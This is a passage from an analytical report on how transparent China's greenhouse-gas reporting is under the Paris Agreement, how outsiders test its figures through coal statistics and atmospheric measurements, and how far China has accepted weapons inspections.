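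New Zealand asked whether China's second BTR would contain emissions projections. China said no, because it had not made enough progress, and added that it was seeking money and technical help. It told the European Union that it lacked long data series and an official model, and that it planned to develop the capacity in the "mid-to-long term". China thus gave one gap in its reporting, the missing series of past emissions, as a reason for another.

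Canada asked how China now calculates carbon intensity. China replied that it has widened the measure beyond fuel burned for energy to include coal, oil and gas that factories use as raw material for products such as ammonia, methanol and ethylene. This change affects comparisons between new and old intensity figures. Canada also asked how China uses atmospheric measurements to check its inventory, and China said it had tried such comparisons internally but did not rely on them.

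Some questions touched on how ambitious China's targets were, which reviewers are not allowed to judge. Japan pointed out that China had already passed its 2030 target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, and asked whether it would raise the target. China replied that it had no plans to, and pointed to its new target of 3,600 gigawatts by 2035.

The questioning in the session was mild. After the presentations, 24 governments put 148 questions to the 37 countries, and time ran out for 42 of the questions. China answered two of those afterwards in writing. The Cook Islands had asked how China's renewable industry could help small islands, and Canada had asked about coal. China (2026) replied to Canada that coal's share of primary energy had fallen from 72.4% two decades earlier to 53.2% in 2024. Neither the questions nor the answers came close to a finding that any Chinese figure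 was wrong. The written phase did get China to state publicly what its next report would leave out, which no government had managed under the old system.

### Other large developing countries, and the United States

China has kept pace with its peers. By July 2026, 134 countries had filed a first BTR, 86 had completed a review and 49 had been through the questioning, according to UN Climate Change (2026). Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Argentina were questioned in the same session as China. India and South Africa, China's other partners in the BASIC group, were not, though South Africa questioned other countries.

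China compares less well with Annex I countries, which still file a full inventory every year. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* lists the inventories that arrived in spring 2026. Ukraine, which is poorer than China and at war, filed on 14 April, and Kazakhstan filed two days later. Both have far fewer sources to count and many years of practice, so this does not prove that China could immediately do the same. It does show that national wealth is not the deciding factor.

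The United States, which demanded all this in 2009, has stopped taking part. It left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, the UN no longer lists it among the countries that owe a second BTR, and no American asked or answered a question in June. It had stopped reporting before it left. It still owed an annual inventory under the 1992 convention in April 2025, but the table of submissions in UNFCCC (2025) gives no date for it, while Russia and Ukraine both have dates. In January 2026 President Donald Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the convention, which would end the remaining duty to report.

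In 2026 China answered questions about its emissions and the United States did not, although the older American inventories, which run year by year back to 1990, are still much fuller than anything China has published. There is no sign that Beijing used the American exit as a reason to do less. China went through the questioning five months after the United States left. The following month, at a workshop in Wuhu, it joined the UN in training experts from 24 developing countries to prepare reports, handle reviews and use the flexibility provisions. Its participation does not seem to depend on American participation, at least for obligations as light as these.

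### Could China not report more, or would it not?

China officially blames a lack of capacity, and some of this explanation is convincing. An outside study by the Initiative for Climate Action Transparency (2021) had already found that China needed more stable reporting teams and regular data collection. When Britain asked about foreign funding, China gave an unflattering and therefore believable answer. It said that the information was scattered across ministries and provinces, that there was no national database, and that officials had to collect and check the information project by project.

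Lack of money is a weaker excuse. Chen put China's public spending on climate at about 3 trillion yuan between 2020 and 2022, and the international support it received in those years at about $2.62 billion, roughly 0.6% of that spending. With that budget, China can pay for statisticians. As with the update reports, its requests for foreign help make more sense as a claim to support under the 1992 treaty than as a sign that it lacks money.

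Incapacity and unwillingness are better weighed gap by gap, because the evidence differs.

China says that at the end of 2024 its statistics were not ready for a 2022 inventory. Yet in spring 2026 it told South Korea what share of its energy came from non-fossil sources in 2025. People's Daily Online's *China steps up efforts to combat climate change* (2026) reported by the start of November that carbon intensity in 2025 was 17.7% lower than in 2020. Calculating that figure requires an estimate of national carbon dioxide emissions from energy, so China can produce one within ten months of the year's end.

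The gap is partly a choice. Energy produces 77% of China's emissions, and China could have published the energy part of its 2022 inventory, marked as provisional. A full inventory does take longer than a quick estimate, because emissions from herds, soils, forests and landfills take longer to count than those from coal.

**The missing early years.** Lack of capacity is a good explanation for the missing land-use data but a poor one for the missing energy data, since China was able to report coal's share of its energy supply two decades back. Concealment is an unlikely motive, because China published an inventory for 1994 long ago and other bodies estimate its fuel emissions for every year. More likely, China left the years out because reconstructing three decades of data is a lot of work and the rules don't reward it. The same reason probably explains the lack of a quality-control plan, since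 writing one takes no data and China didn't say why it had none.

China looks most unwilling to report when it comes to emissions projections. Chen told governments that China needs about 25.2 trillion yuan for climate action from 2024 to 2030 and 243 trillion from 2031 to 2060. China told Canada that these estimates came from a review of studies by Tsinghua University, the government's own climate strategy centre and others. Estimating the cost of a transition up to 2060 requires assuming some path for emissions, so Chinese researchers evidently have scenarios, but there is no official projection. China has promised that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030 but has not said at what level. An official projection would give that level, and other governments could then hold China to it. Beijing feared something close to this in 2009, when it struck the long-term targets out of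 the Copenhagen text. That fear may explain why there is no official projection, but this is an inference, since no Chinese official has given it as the reason.

In all three gaps, China treats the looser rule as the one that applies. In 2019 it told experts that emission factors and a consistent time series were "not mandatory", and did not supply them. Once the Paris rules made it compulsory to explain a recalculation, it explained one in detail. Where it had a choice, it mostly did the minimum. A wish to save effort fits this pattern better than inability or a wish to hide bad figures, though projections are probably an exception.

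China's second BTR, due on 31 December 2026, will test this. The UN's list showed no report from China on 20 May, nor from India, Brazil, South Africa or Indonesia, and Jean said in June that no country had yet filed a complete one. China appears not to have filed by early December either, but that means little because it filed on the last available day in 2024. If it claims the same flexibilities on which years to report, it will owe five inventories, for 2005 and for 2020 to 2023, instead of the 35 required under the standard rule. An inventory for 2024, or a date for supplying the missing years, would be good evidence that the gaps close as the data improve.

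## Can outsiders tell whether China's figures are true?

Independent scientists test whether China's figures are right, which was not the job of the UN's reviewers or of the governments that questioned China. The scientists can do this without Beijing's permission. Some redo the calculation from other records, such as coal mined and imported or steel and cement produced. Others measure gases in the air and work back to where they came from, a method called inversion.

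Outsiders can estimate how much coal China used by adding net imports to production and subtracting whatever went into stock. Researchers call the result "apparent consumption". The trade figures are easy to check because exporting countries keep their own records, but China mines most of its own coal, and the production figure comes from Chinese officials. Agreement among outside estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Behind the Data* (2023), by the Beijing think tank iGDP, found that most research institutions publish similar figures for China's energy emissions, and that energy data from BP and the International Energy Agency closely match China's own. They match largely because both organisations start from Chinese statistics.

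Inversion at least partly avoids those statistics. A station downwind of China records clean background air most of the time and a spike when a polluted plume arrives. A weather model traces the wind backwards to show which areas the plume crossed. Modellers then start with a rough map of emissions, calculate what the station would have recorded if the map were right, and adjust it until the calculated and measured values agree. Where measurements are sparse, the result stays close to the starting map. The method can locate emissions to within a few provinces but not to a particular factory, and it works far better for some gases than for others.

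### Counting the coal

China publishes energy statistics for the whole country and for each province, and the provincial figures should add up to the national ones. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) calculated emissions from both. For 2010, the national statistics gave 7,693 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the provincial statistics gave 9,084 million. The gap was 18% of the national figure, about as large as Japan's annual emissions.

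The National Bureau of Statistics blamed the gap between provincial and national figures on different factors for converting fuels into standard units. But tonnes of raw coal need no conversion, and the gap there was even wider, with the provinces reporting 747 million tonnes (24%) more than the central government. Small mines and coal-washing plants often kept no proper records. Guan and colleagues also described political pressure in both directions. The central government judged local officials on economic growth, so they had reason to overstate output and the energy used to produce it, while national energy-efficiency targets encouraged the central government to report low coal figures.

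A national economic census covering 2013 then showed that the national figures had been too low. According to *The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data* (Mathews and Tan, 2015), the official figure for coal burned in 2012 rose from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the revision added 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (11%) to China's emissions for 2013 and 7.6 billion tonnes to the total since 2000.

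Outsiders had two warnings before the revision. In 2012, apparent consumption was 274 million tonnes above the coal use that Beijing reported, which is less than half of the eventual correction. The provinces' total was 24% above the national one:

3.5 × 1.24 = 4.3 billion tonnes

The revised figure of 4.1 billion falls between these two estimates, closer to the provinces'. Careful readers of the published tables could tell that the national figure was probably too low, but they could not tell by how much until China conducted its own census.

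Newspapers treated the revision as evidence that China had been hiding coal. Mathews and Tan disagreed, because the same revision raised China's non-fossil energy by 15 to 22%, and a government trying to look green would have had little reason to understate the output of its dams and wind farms. That is a good argument against a plan in Beijing to hide coal, and China also published the higher coal figures a few months before the Paris conference. Individual firms may still have misreported, and Mathews and Tan themselves suspected that steel mills and mines built without approval had not reported their energy use properly.

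Errors in level matter less for China's climate target than one might expect. The target compares carbon intensity in two years:

(emissions in 2030 ÷ GDP in 2030) ÷ (emissions in 2005 ÷ GDP in 2005)

If China understates emissions by 13% in both years, the percentage change between them is still correct. Only an error that changes over time would distort it, and Chinese coal data have been more reliable on trends than on levels. Korsbakken and colleagues found that later revisions changed annual growth in coal use by an average of 0.38 percentage points, though the growth figure for one year changed by 4.9 points.

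### Carbon per tonne

The other main input is the coal's carbon content. *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2015) gave the first estimate of China's emissions based on large-scale measurements of its coal. The team used 602 samples from the 100 largest mining areas and separate data from 4,243 mines. They found that a tonne of Chinese coal emits about 40% less carbon dioxide than the UN's standard value implied, mainly because it contains more ash (27%, against 14% in American coal) and gives less heat.

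Their estimate for 2013 was 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 14% below the figure in the European Commission's widely used database. Their estimate for 2005 was 12% below the figure China had reported to the UN. The most thorough independent test at the time therefore suggested that China had overstated its emissions.

That conclusion has weakened since. Korsbakken and colleagues pointed out that Liu's team had finished before the coal revision, and the revision raises the team's total. Other researchers disputed the carbon content the team used. Liu and colleagues put the uncertainty of their estimate at 7.3% either way, which for 2013 is about 670 million tonnes of CO2, more than most countries emit in a year. Chen et al. (2018) traced the differences among the leading estimates to the same two inputs, fuel burned and carbon per unit of fuel. An outsider can recalculate both, but has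 to get the coal samples from somebody inside China.

### A banned gas from eastern China

Inversion had its clearest success with CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas once common in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010. There is almost no natural source, so new emissions beyond the slow leak from old foam mean that someone is making it. By 2013 the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, chiefly Shandong and Hebei provinces, from plumes that reached stations in South Korea and Japan. The American atmospheric agency later published updated figures in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), in thousands of tonnes a year:

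| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile sent investigators to talk to foam makers. It said the amounts these companies admitted using could explain most of the emissions. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* reports that Chinese officials were following up on the agency's findings but could not confirm its calculations.

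China's environment ministry found 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production from 2010 to 2018 and destroyed about 84 tonnes, according to ministry figures reported by the trade news site Cooling Post. NOAA estimates in a fact sheet that illegal production left an extra 75,000 tonnes in Chinese products by 2019. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because inspectors destroy only what is on site when they arrive, but the ministry had clearly missed most of the trade.

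The ministry then acted forcefully. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which China sent to the ozone treaty's members, describes the demolition of two secret factories in July 2018 and a third the following May. One was behind a seafood workshop. Officials inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and 656 more in 2019. They also posted teams at all 16 plants that produce the main raw material as a by-product, and ordered those plants to install online monitoring. The ministry invited foreign organisations, including the Environmental Investigation Agency, to an event in Shandong, where some visitors saw the monitoring system working and toured chemical plants.

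Emissions from eastern China began to fall in 2018, the year scientists announced the anomaly, and were back to their earlier level by 2019. The discovery from abroad probably caused much of this decline, since illegal production had gone on for years before it. China afterwards let foreigners see some sites on a guided visit, but Chinese inspectors found and closed the factories.

### What the air can show

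Another gas has turned out worse for China's reporting. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and factories are supposed to destroy it as far as practicable. It also has hardly any natural source, so checking the world total takes only a short sum. One part per trillion of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. The concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion in 2023, and about 2,000 tonnes of the gas broke down during the year:

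0.97 × 12,400 + 2,000 ≈ 14,000 tonnes emitted

Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, used a fuller model and estimated global HFC-23 emissions at 14,200 tonnes, several times what countries' reports imply. Measurements at the Gosan station in South Korea put eastern China's emissions at 5,600 tonnes, give or take 700, but China reported 900 for the whole country. China generated 19,200 tonnes of the gas that year, so its report implies that it kept 95% out of the air, while the measurements allow at most about 71%. The most likely explanation is that known factories destroyed less of the gas than they reported, rather than that a secret plant was emitting it.

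The difference of 4,700 tonnes is equivalent to about 58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of HFC-23 causes some 12,400 times as much warming. That is only 0.4% of China's total emissions, but scientists outside the country still found it. Measured HFC-23 emissions from north-western Europe were also several times what its governments had reported, though the amounts were tiny. With this method, Montzka and colleagues could assign only 43% of world HFC-23 emissions to any region, and there was no recent regional estimate for India, Russia or the United States.

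In 2026, China told Canada that it does not rely on atmospheric measurements to check its inventory. According to the UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), China does use satellite images of fires to estimate emissions from burning straw. But it considers that inversions, which estimate emissions from atmospheric measurements, still have "significant uncertainties", because their results varied more from year to year than its calculated figures.

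For carbon dioxide, China is largely right. Forests and soils absorb and release enormous amounts of it, and an inversion estimates the difference between what chimneys emit and what the land takes up. When China changed its method for land use, its reported uptake rose by over 500 million tonnes, and an inversion could not easily distinguish an error of that size in the forest figures from one in the coal figures. Satellite measurements of carbon dioxide have the same problem, and modellers often start from emission maps built on Chinese energy statistics. But China's point about yearly variation is weak. Forests absorb much less in a drought year, and an inventory smooths that out, so some of the variation that China treats as error may be real.

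Outsiders can partly check China's methane emissions using atmospheric measurements. In one 2025 test, modellers used these measurements to adjust two starting inventories that were 6.0 million tonnes of methane apart, and the resulting estimates were 2.3 million apart. That is a useful reduction, equal to the warming from about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. South of 30 degrees north, where there were fewer observations, the gap narrowed only from 5.8 to 4.8 million. This is unlikely to improve quickly, because satellites need clear skies to measure methane and southern China is often cloudy. Even if two estimates converge, an error in the wind model could affect both. Still, other countries already use such data. UNFCCC reviewers recorded that Canada estimates some oil and gas emissions from atmospheric measurements because its older methods were inaccurate.

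China's answer fails for fluorinated gases because the uncertainty at Gosan is a small fraction of the discrepancy. China told Canada that it tracks production of these gases through an annual survey of companies, a method that depends on what the companies choose to report.

### Falsified coal tests

Chinese regulators themselves found the most direct evidence of false climate data. The national carbon market opened in July 2021 for power companies that together emitted about 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A company that emits more than its allowance has to buy permits, so it gains by reporting low emissions. It could have its coal tested in a laboratory or accept a default value for carbon content, which the ministry had deliberately set high, at 33.56 tonnes of carbon per terajoule of heat. Liu and colleagues had measured an average of 26.6. A plant with no test results therefore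 had to report about 26% more carbon than its coal probably contained, which gave it a strong incentive to invent the results.

Some companies falsified their emissions data. In 2021 the authorities in Inner Mongolia exposed a company in Ordos that had altered its laboratory reports. After inspections late that year, the environment ministry named four consulting and testing firms in March 2022 for forging or altering test reports, preparing false coal samples and distorting the conclusions of emissions reports. These firms were part of the system meant to guarantee the data. At the time the maximum fine for a false report was 30,000 yuan, far less than the permits could be worth. A State Council regulation in force since May 2024 sets fines of at least 500,000 yuan.

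The fraud could also distort China's national inventory, because the country bases its national emission factors for coal mainly on what companies report to this market. If false tests lowered the average carbon content by 1%, they would cut the reported emissions of the companies in the market by 45 million tonnes, and the officials compiling the inventory could repeat the error without knowing it. No published estimate shows how much the false tests affected the national figure. Inspectors found the tests, which a satellite could not have detected, by comparing paperwork, samples and laboratory records on site. They had that access because they worked for the Chinese state.

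### A change in how carbon intensity is counted

In March 2026, China's new five-year plan reported that carbon intensity fell 17.7% between 2020 and 2025, just short of the 18% target. Earlier official figures had suggested that China would miss the target by a wide margin. Carbon Brief's *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* concluded that the government had changed which emissions it counts. A footnote in the latest statistical bulletin now refers to emissions from "energy activities and industrial production".

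The size of the change follows from simple arithmetic. China's official growth rates make its economy about 30% larger in 2025 than in 2020, so emissions on the new basis were:

1.30 × (1 − 0.177) = 1.07 times the 2020 level

According to The Standard's *China's new carbon metrics erased half of emissions growth*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper, the old basis gives about twice that growth, or 14%. Intensity would then have fallen by only about 12%:

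1 − 1.14 ÷ 1.30 = 0.12

China doesn't publish its method, so the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air had to reconstruct it from GDP and fuel data. The Centre's modelling suggested that China had stopped counting fossil fuels used as raw materials, a growing use in the chemical industry, and started counting emissions from industrial processes. Many of those process emissions come from cement, whose output has been falling. Both changes would make the trend look better. China's planning and environment ministries did not immediately respond to The Standard's questions.

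China's defenders have a case. A commentary on the Chinese news site DBW (2026) argued that the changes follow international norms and that the United States also revises its past emissions. The United States does, but its inventory explains each method and recalculates the whole series, so a reader can separate a real fall in emissions from a change of definition. A more careful reply in Dialogue Earth argued that estimating emissions from intensity figures is risky, because GDP figures change and China does not routinely publish process emissions. It also noted that the Paris pledge for 2030 depends on the inventory and the transparency reports, which the five-year plan cannot alter.

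That last point is correct, but it leaves China with two measures under the same name. The one it described to Canada counts fossil fuels used as raw materials but not cement. If the researchers are right, the one in the five-year plan does nearly the reverse. Outsiders noticed within about two months because the new figure did not match official data already published. Nothing so far suggests that anyone falsified a number, but outsiders cannot confirm the 17.7% until China publishes the method.

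### How large an error would outsiders notice?

These cases support rough thresholds, which depend on the gas and on whether the error is in the level or the trend.

| Type of figure | Error that outsiders would probably notice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated gases, eastern China | A few thousand tonnes, under 1% of China's total emissions | CFC-11 and HFC-23 |
| Methane, whole country | Several million tonnes | The 2025 inversion test |
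| Carbon dioxide, level in one year | Roughly 10%, or about a billion tonnes | The coal revision; Liu and colleagues' error range |
| Carbon dioxide, growth over five years | About 7% of emissions, perhaps less | The carbon-intensity change |
| Carbon dioxide saved by a single policy | No reliable limit | No outside method measures it |

The threshold for detecting a false level of carbon dioxide emissions is the least certain. In 2012 outsiders could see an inconsistency of about 8% in the coal statistics, which turned out to be part of a larger error. It was visible because nobody had made the tables agree. A government determined to deceive would have to adjust mining, rail, electricity, steel and provincial figures together every year, and keep import figures consistent with the exports Australia and Indonesia report. That would be hard to sustain for an error of 10% but perhaps feasible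 for one of 3%, which is still nearly 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Detection also takes time. Illegal CFC-11 emissions had continued for about five years before scientists announced them.

Obama told reporters in Copenhagen that satellites could monitor a good deal of what the agreed process did not reveal. This was too optimistic for carbon dioxide, and it still is. But ground stations have revealed more about fluorinated gases than the 2009 negotiators could have learned from expert review, without requiring anything from China.

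Remote measurement has reduced the need for foreign inspectors only when a substance has no natural source, its emissions are large enough to stand out downwind, and the government will send its own inspectors once someone else has found the problem. CFC-11 met all three conditions. HFC-23 meets the first two, and measured emissions from eastern China have fallen from their 2019 peak of 8,000 tonnes but remain far above what China reports. For the two inputs that determine most of China's total emissions, tonnes of coal and carbon per tonne, the decisive evidence is still in company records and laboratories, which only Chinese officials have the right to inspect.

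## Has China accepted more intrusive inspections for weapons?

Since the late 1990s, foreign inspectors checking for chemical weapons have been visiting Chinese factories, reading their records and occasionally taking samples. China agreed to this when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it has also opened some civilian nuclear plants to inspection. It has signed a nuclear test ban that would let inspectors search a suspected test site, though the ban has never taken effect. It refuses to join talks on cutting its nuclear arsenal.

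### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places the same duties on every member, including the United States and Russia. Each government declares which of its civilian plants make or use chemicals that could be used in weapons. The convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), chooses which plants to visit and sends its own inspectors. In 2015 more than 80 of the 191 members had plants open to these visits, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), so the rules did not single China out.

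China has received more inspections than any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, reports 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. Many of the other 193 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War. The convention requires Japan to pay for destroying them, and Japan has missed four deadlines. The convention therefore gives China a legal claim on Japan and an international agency to monitor the clean-up, which few other members get.

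How often inspectors come depends on the chemical. China counted 1,425 declared plants in its official report on carrying out the convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. In 2016 its industrial plants received 28 inspections:

| Type of plant | Declared in 2015 | Inspections in 2016 | Inspections as a share of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals with a weapons use and limited commercial output | 38 | 8 | 21% |
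| Chemicals with a weapons use that industry makes in bulk | 176 | 7 | 4% |
| Other organic chemicals | 1,211 | 13 | 1% |

At those rates, a plant in the top row could expect a visit about every five years, and an ordinary organic chemicals plant about once in 90 years. Inspectors took and analysed samples on one of the 28 visits. Coverage is thin, but foreign inspectors go inside the plants, and the Chinese government does not choose which plants they visit.

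China has complained about the burden of chemical weapons inspections without trying to leave the treaty. When the OPCW's director-general criticised China in 2022 over the resumption of inspections after the pandemic, China (2022) called the criticism "inconsistent with the facts" and asked the agency to respect its Covid-19 rules. China (2023) reported 75 industrial inspections between 2018 and 2022, an average of 15 a year, and said it had set up five temporary points of entry and let teams in during public holidays. It asked for fewer repeat visits to plants that handle a group of chemicals used in flame retardants, and proposed treating plants last inspected long ago as never inspected. The OPCW expected the number of countries with uninspected ordinary plants to fall from 50 to 30. Visits would then concentrate on the remaining countries, and China, which has the most plants, presumably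 expected to be one of them.

Routine inspectors see only what a government has declared. For other sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, in which one member can demand that the OPCW examine any site in another member's territory, including military bases. The accused government cannot refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much of the site the team sees. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. China has thus accepted inspections of undeclared sites on paper, but whether it would allow one in practice is untested.

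### Civilian nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries, including China, to have nuclear weapons. Other members must place all their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it goes into bombs. The five have no such obligation, but each has volunteered some civilian sites for safeguards to make the arrangement look less unfair.

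China was the last of the five to do so. Its delegate surprised the agency's annual conference in September 1985 by offering to open some civilian installations, without saying which, as Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported. The resulting agreement took effect on 18 September 1989. IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989), the French text, sets out how it works:

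- China gives the agency a list of peaceful facilities and can add or remove any of them.
- The agency chooses which facilities on the list to inspect.
- China must consent to each inspector. If it keeps refusing, the agency's board can take up the matter.
- Inspectors check China's records of nuclear material against their own measurements.
- China can insist that inspectors study sensitive design information on Chinese territory, without taking it away.
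- China can withdraw material from safeguards by notifying the agency, and either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

Inspectors can therefore confirm that a given quantity of uranium is still where China said it was, or that China took it out openly, but they cannot establish how much China has elsewhere. In its findings for 2022, quoted in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), the agency reported that France, Russia and the United Kingdom withdrew no material that year. It did not report the same for China or the United States, which suggests that at least one of them withdrew some.

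The list has grown from nine facilities in 2004 to 30. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes them as power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line. It mentions no reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used fuel. The agency applied safeguards at only two Chinese sites in 2024, one power reactor and the enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), although China had 59 power reactors running by the end of 2025. The agency, not China, limited the number to two. Checking for diversion makes little sense in a country that may lawfully build nuclear weapons, and under the agreement the agency must not spend more than it needs to. The agency chose one site in Russia, one in the United States and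 three each in France and the United Kingdom.

China differs more from the Western nuclear powers over the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA designed after discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme. In countries without nuclear weapons, the protocol gives inspectors "complementary access", which means short-notice visits to places outside the usual inspections. China signed its version on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force on 28 March 2002 (IAEA (2026)). Beijing often points out that it was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force. China agreed to supply more information, but its protocol, like Russia's, has no complementary access. The American protocol includes it on terms close to those of other countries, and the French and British ones include a limited form.

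### The test ban

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. According to the Acronym Institute, China wanted to finish a series of tests first and opposed concluding the treaty before 1996. It exploded a device on 8 June 1996, during the talks, and repeated its support for a ban when it announced the test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 1996). It carried out its last test that July and signed the treaty in September.

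On-site inspections were one of the two issues on which China held out longest in negotiating the nuclear test ban treaty, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. The treaty creates a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. If the evidence points to a test, a member can request an on-site inspection covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. China wanted these requests to be based only on data from the shared network, not on governments' own intelligence, because the United States had far better satellites and sensors and could use them to pick Chinese military sites for a search. China also had a recent grievance. In 1993 American intelligence had wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search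 of the cargo found none.

China lost part of this argument. The final treaty allows evidence from a government's own technical means, such as satellites, if the government collected it in line with international law, which rules out spies' reports. In return, China got a higher threshold for approving an inspection. Approval takes 30 votes on the 51-member Executive Council, more than a simple majority of 26 but fewer than the two-thirds, or 34, that China had asked for.

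The other sticking point was which countries had to join. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists India, Pakistan and Israel among them, along with the five recognised nuclear powers. This protects China from having to accept inspections when its rivals do not, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the Chinese arms control official Sha Zukang said that China's own ratification was "only a matter of time" (The Independent). Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so the treaty is not in force and nobody can request an inspection.

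The monitoring network operates anyway, and China has been slow but cooperative. It agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, and its first station was certified in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. By April 2026, six were certified and two more were going through certification. One station, in Beijing, still had no site. Chinese staff run the stations, so hosting them gives outsiders far less access than an inspection would.

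### Nuclear arms talks

The New START treaty limited the American and Russian arsenals and let each country inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. It expired in February 2026. Washington wants any successor to include China, and the White House said that President Donald Trump had urged three-way talks during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September.

China's reply has barely changed. In its April 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Foreign Ministry wrote that asking China to join three-way disarmament talks at this stage was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic", since its forces were nowhere near those of the United States or Russia. The report said the two largest powers should cut first, and all nuclear-weapon states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". China has not specified how far the others must cut. On 15 October, China's embassy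 in Washington said that arms control consultations with the United States were possible if it created the conditions and respected China's key interests. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the American demand unfair and unrealistic. The two statements are compatible, because consultations need not lead to limits or inspections. "Key interests" probably includes Taiwan, since China suspended such consultations in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

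The argument about numbers is strong because inspections are more dangerous for the weaker side. Independent estimates in 2025 put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American military's at about 3,700. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar whose work UTS (2025) discusses, traces China's arms control diplomacy to its long experience as the weaker nuclear power. A country with a few hundred warheads deters attack partly because its enemy cannot be sure of finding them all, and inspections that revealed their locations would reduce that doubt. The United States risks less from the same disclosure because it has many more warheads and its submarines are hard to find.

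But China's arsenal is also growing quickly, and the refusal keeps the growth out of view. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reported that US intelligence believes China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. China answers that openness about its intentions, above all its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, matters more than openness about numbers, but nobody can inspect intentions.

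China offers smaller gestures. It has an agreement with Russia on giving notice of missile launches, and it warned the United States and others before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. After a submarine missile test in July 2026, the United States and other countries complained that China had not given the usual notice of recent launches. Beijing's reply, in Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026), attacked the complaint as political but did not address the notice itself. In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a nuclear plant in Chongqing that it had abandoned when construction was 85% complete.

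### Which conditions go with acceptance?

Five conditions might explain why China lets inspectors in. The last column assumes that a three-way treaty would copy New START.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards | Test ban | Nuclear arms talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties for everyone | Yes | No, China's are lighter than most | Yes | Disputed |
| International inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes, once in force | No, officers of the rival powers |
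| Declared sites only | In practice, not on paper | Yes | No | Largely |
| Low military cost | Yes | Yes | Only after China finished testing | No |
| Nothing that exposes inferiority | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Result | Regular inspections | Inspections at a few listed sites | Signed, not ratified | Refused |

China will not take on heavier duties than its main rivals do, but the duties need not be equal, since it accepted nuclear safeguards that are deeply unequal in its favour. China's duties were no heavier than its main rivals' in all three regimes it joined, and the 44-country rule in the test ban looks like an attempt to guarantee this.

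International inspectors usually carry out the intrusive inspections China has accepted. But China has also refused them, as in 2009, when it would not let UN experts verify climate measures it paid for itself. And it has accepted inspections without them. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to mutual inspections of troops near their shared borders, carried out by the countries' own officers. That agreement covered a strip of territory and applied to both sides.

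China has signed two treaties that allow inspectors to search places it never listed, but OPCW and IAEA inspectors have only ever entered Chinese sites that China had declared or offered. This record suggests that China would open a listed site to inspectors, but it provides almost no evidence about whether China would accept a surprise visit elsewhere.

The record best fits the explanation that China's position depends on how much military disadvantage it expects from inspections. The test ban is the most useful case because China's position changed while the proposal stayed much the same. China held out for more time while it still had tests to run, then signed two months after its last one. It also favours a binding inspection system for biological weapons and an internationally verifiable ban on making fissile material for bombs, but this is weaker evidence because neither treaty is close,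 so China has not had to give anything up.

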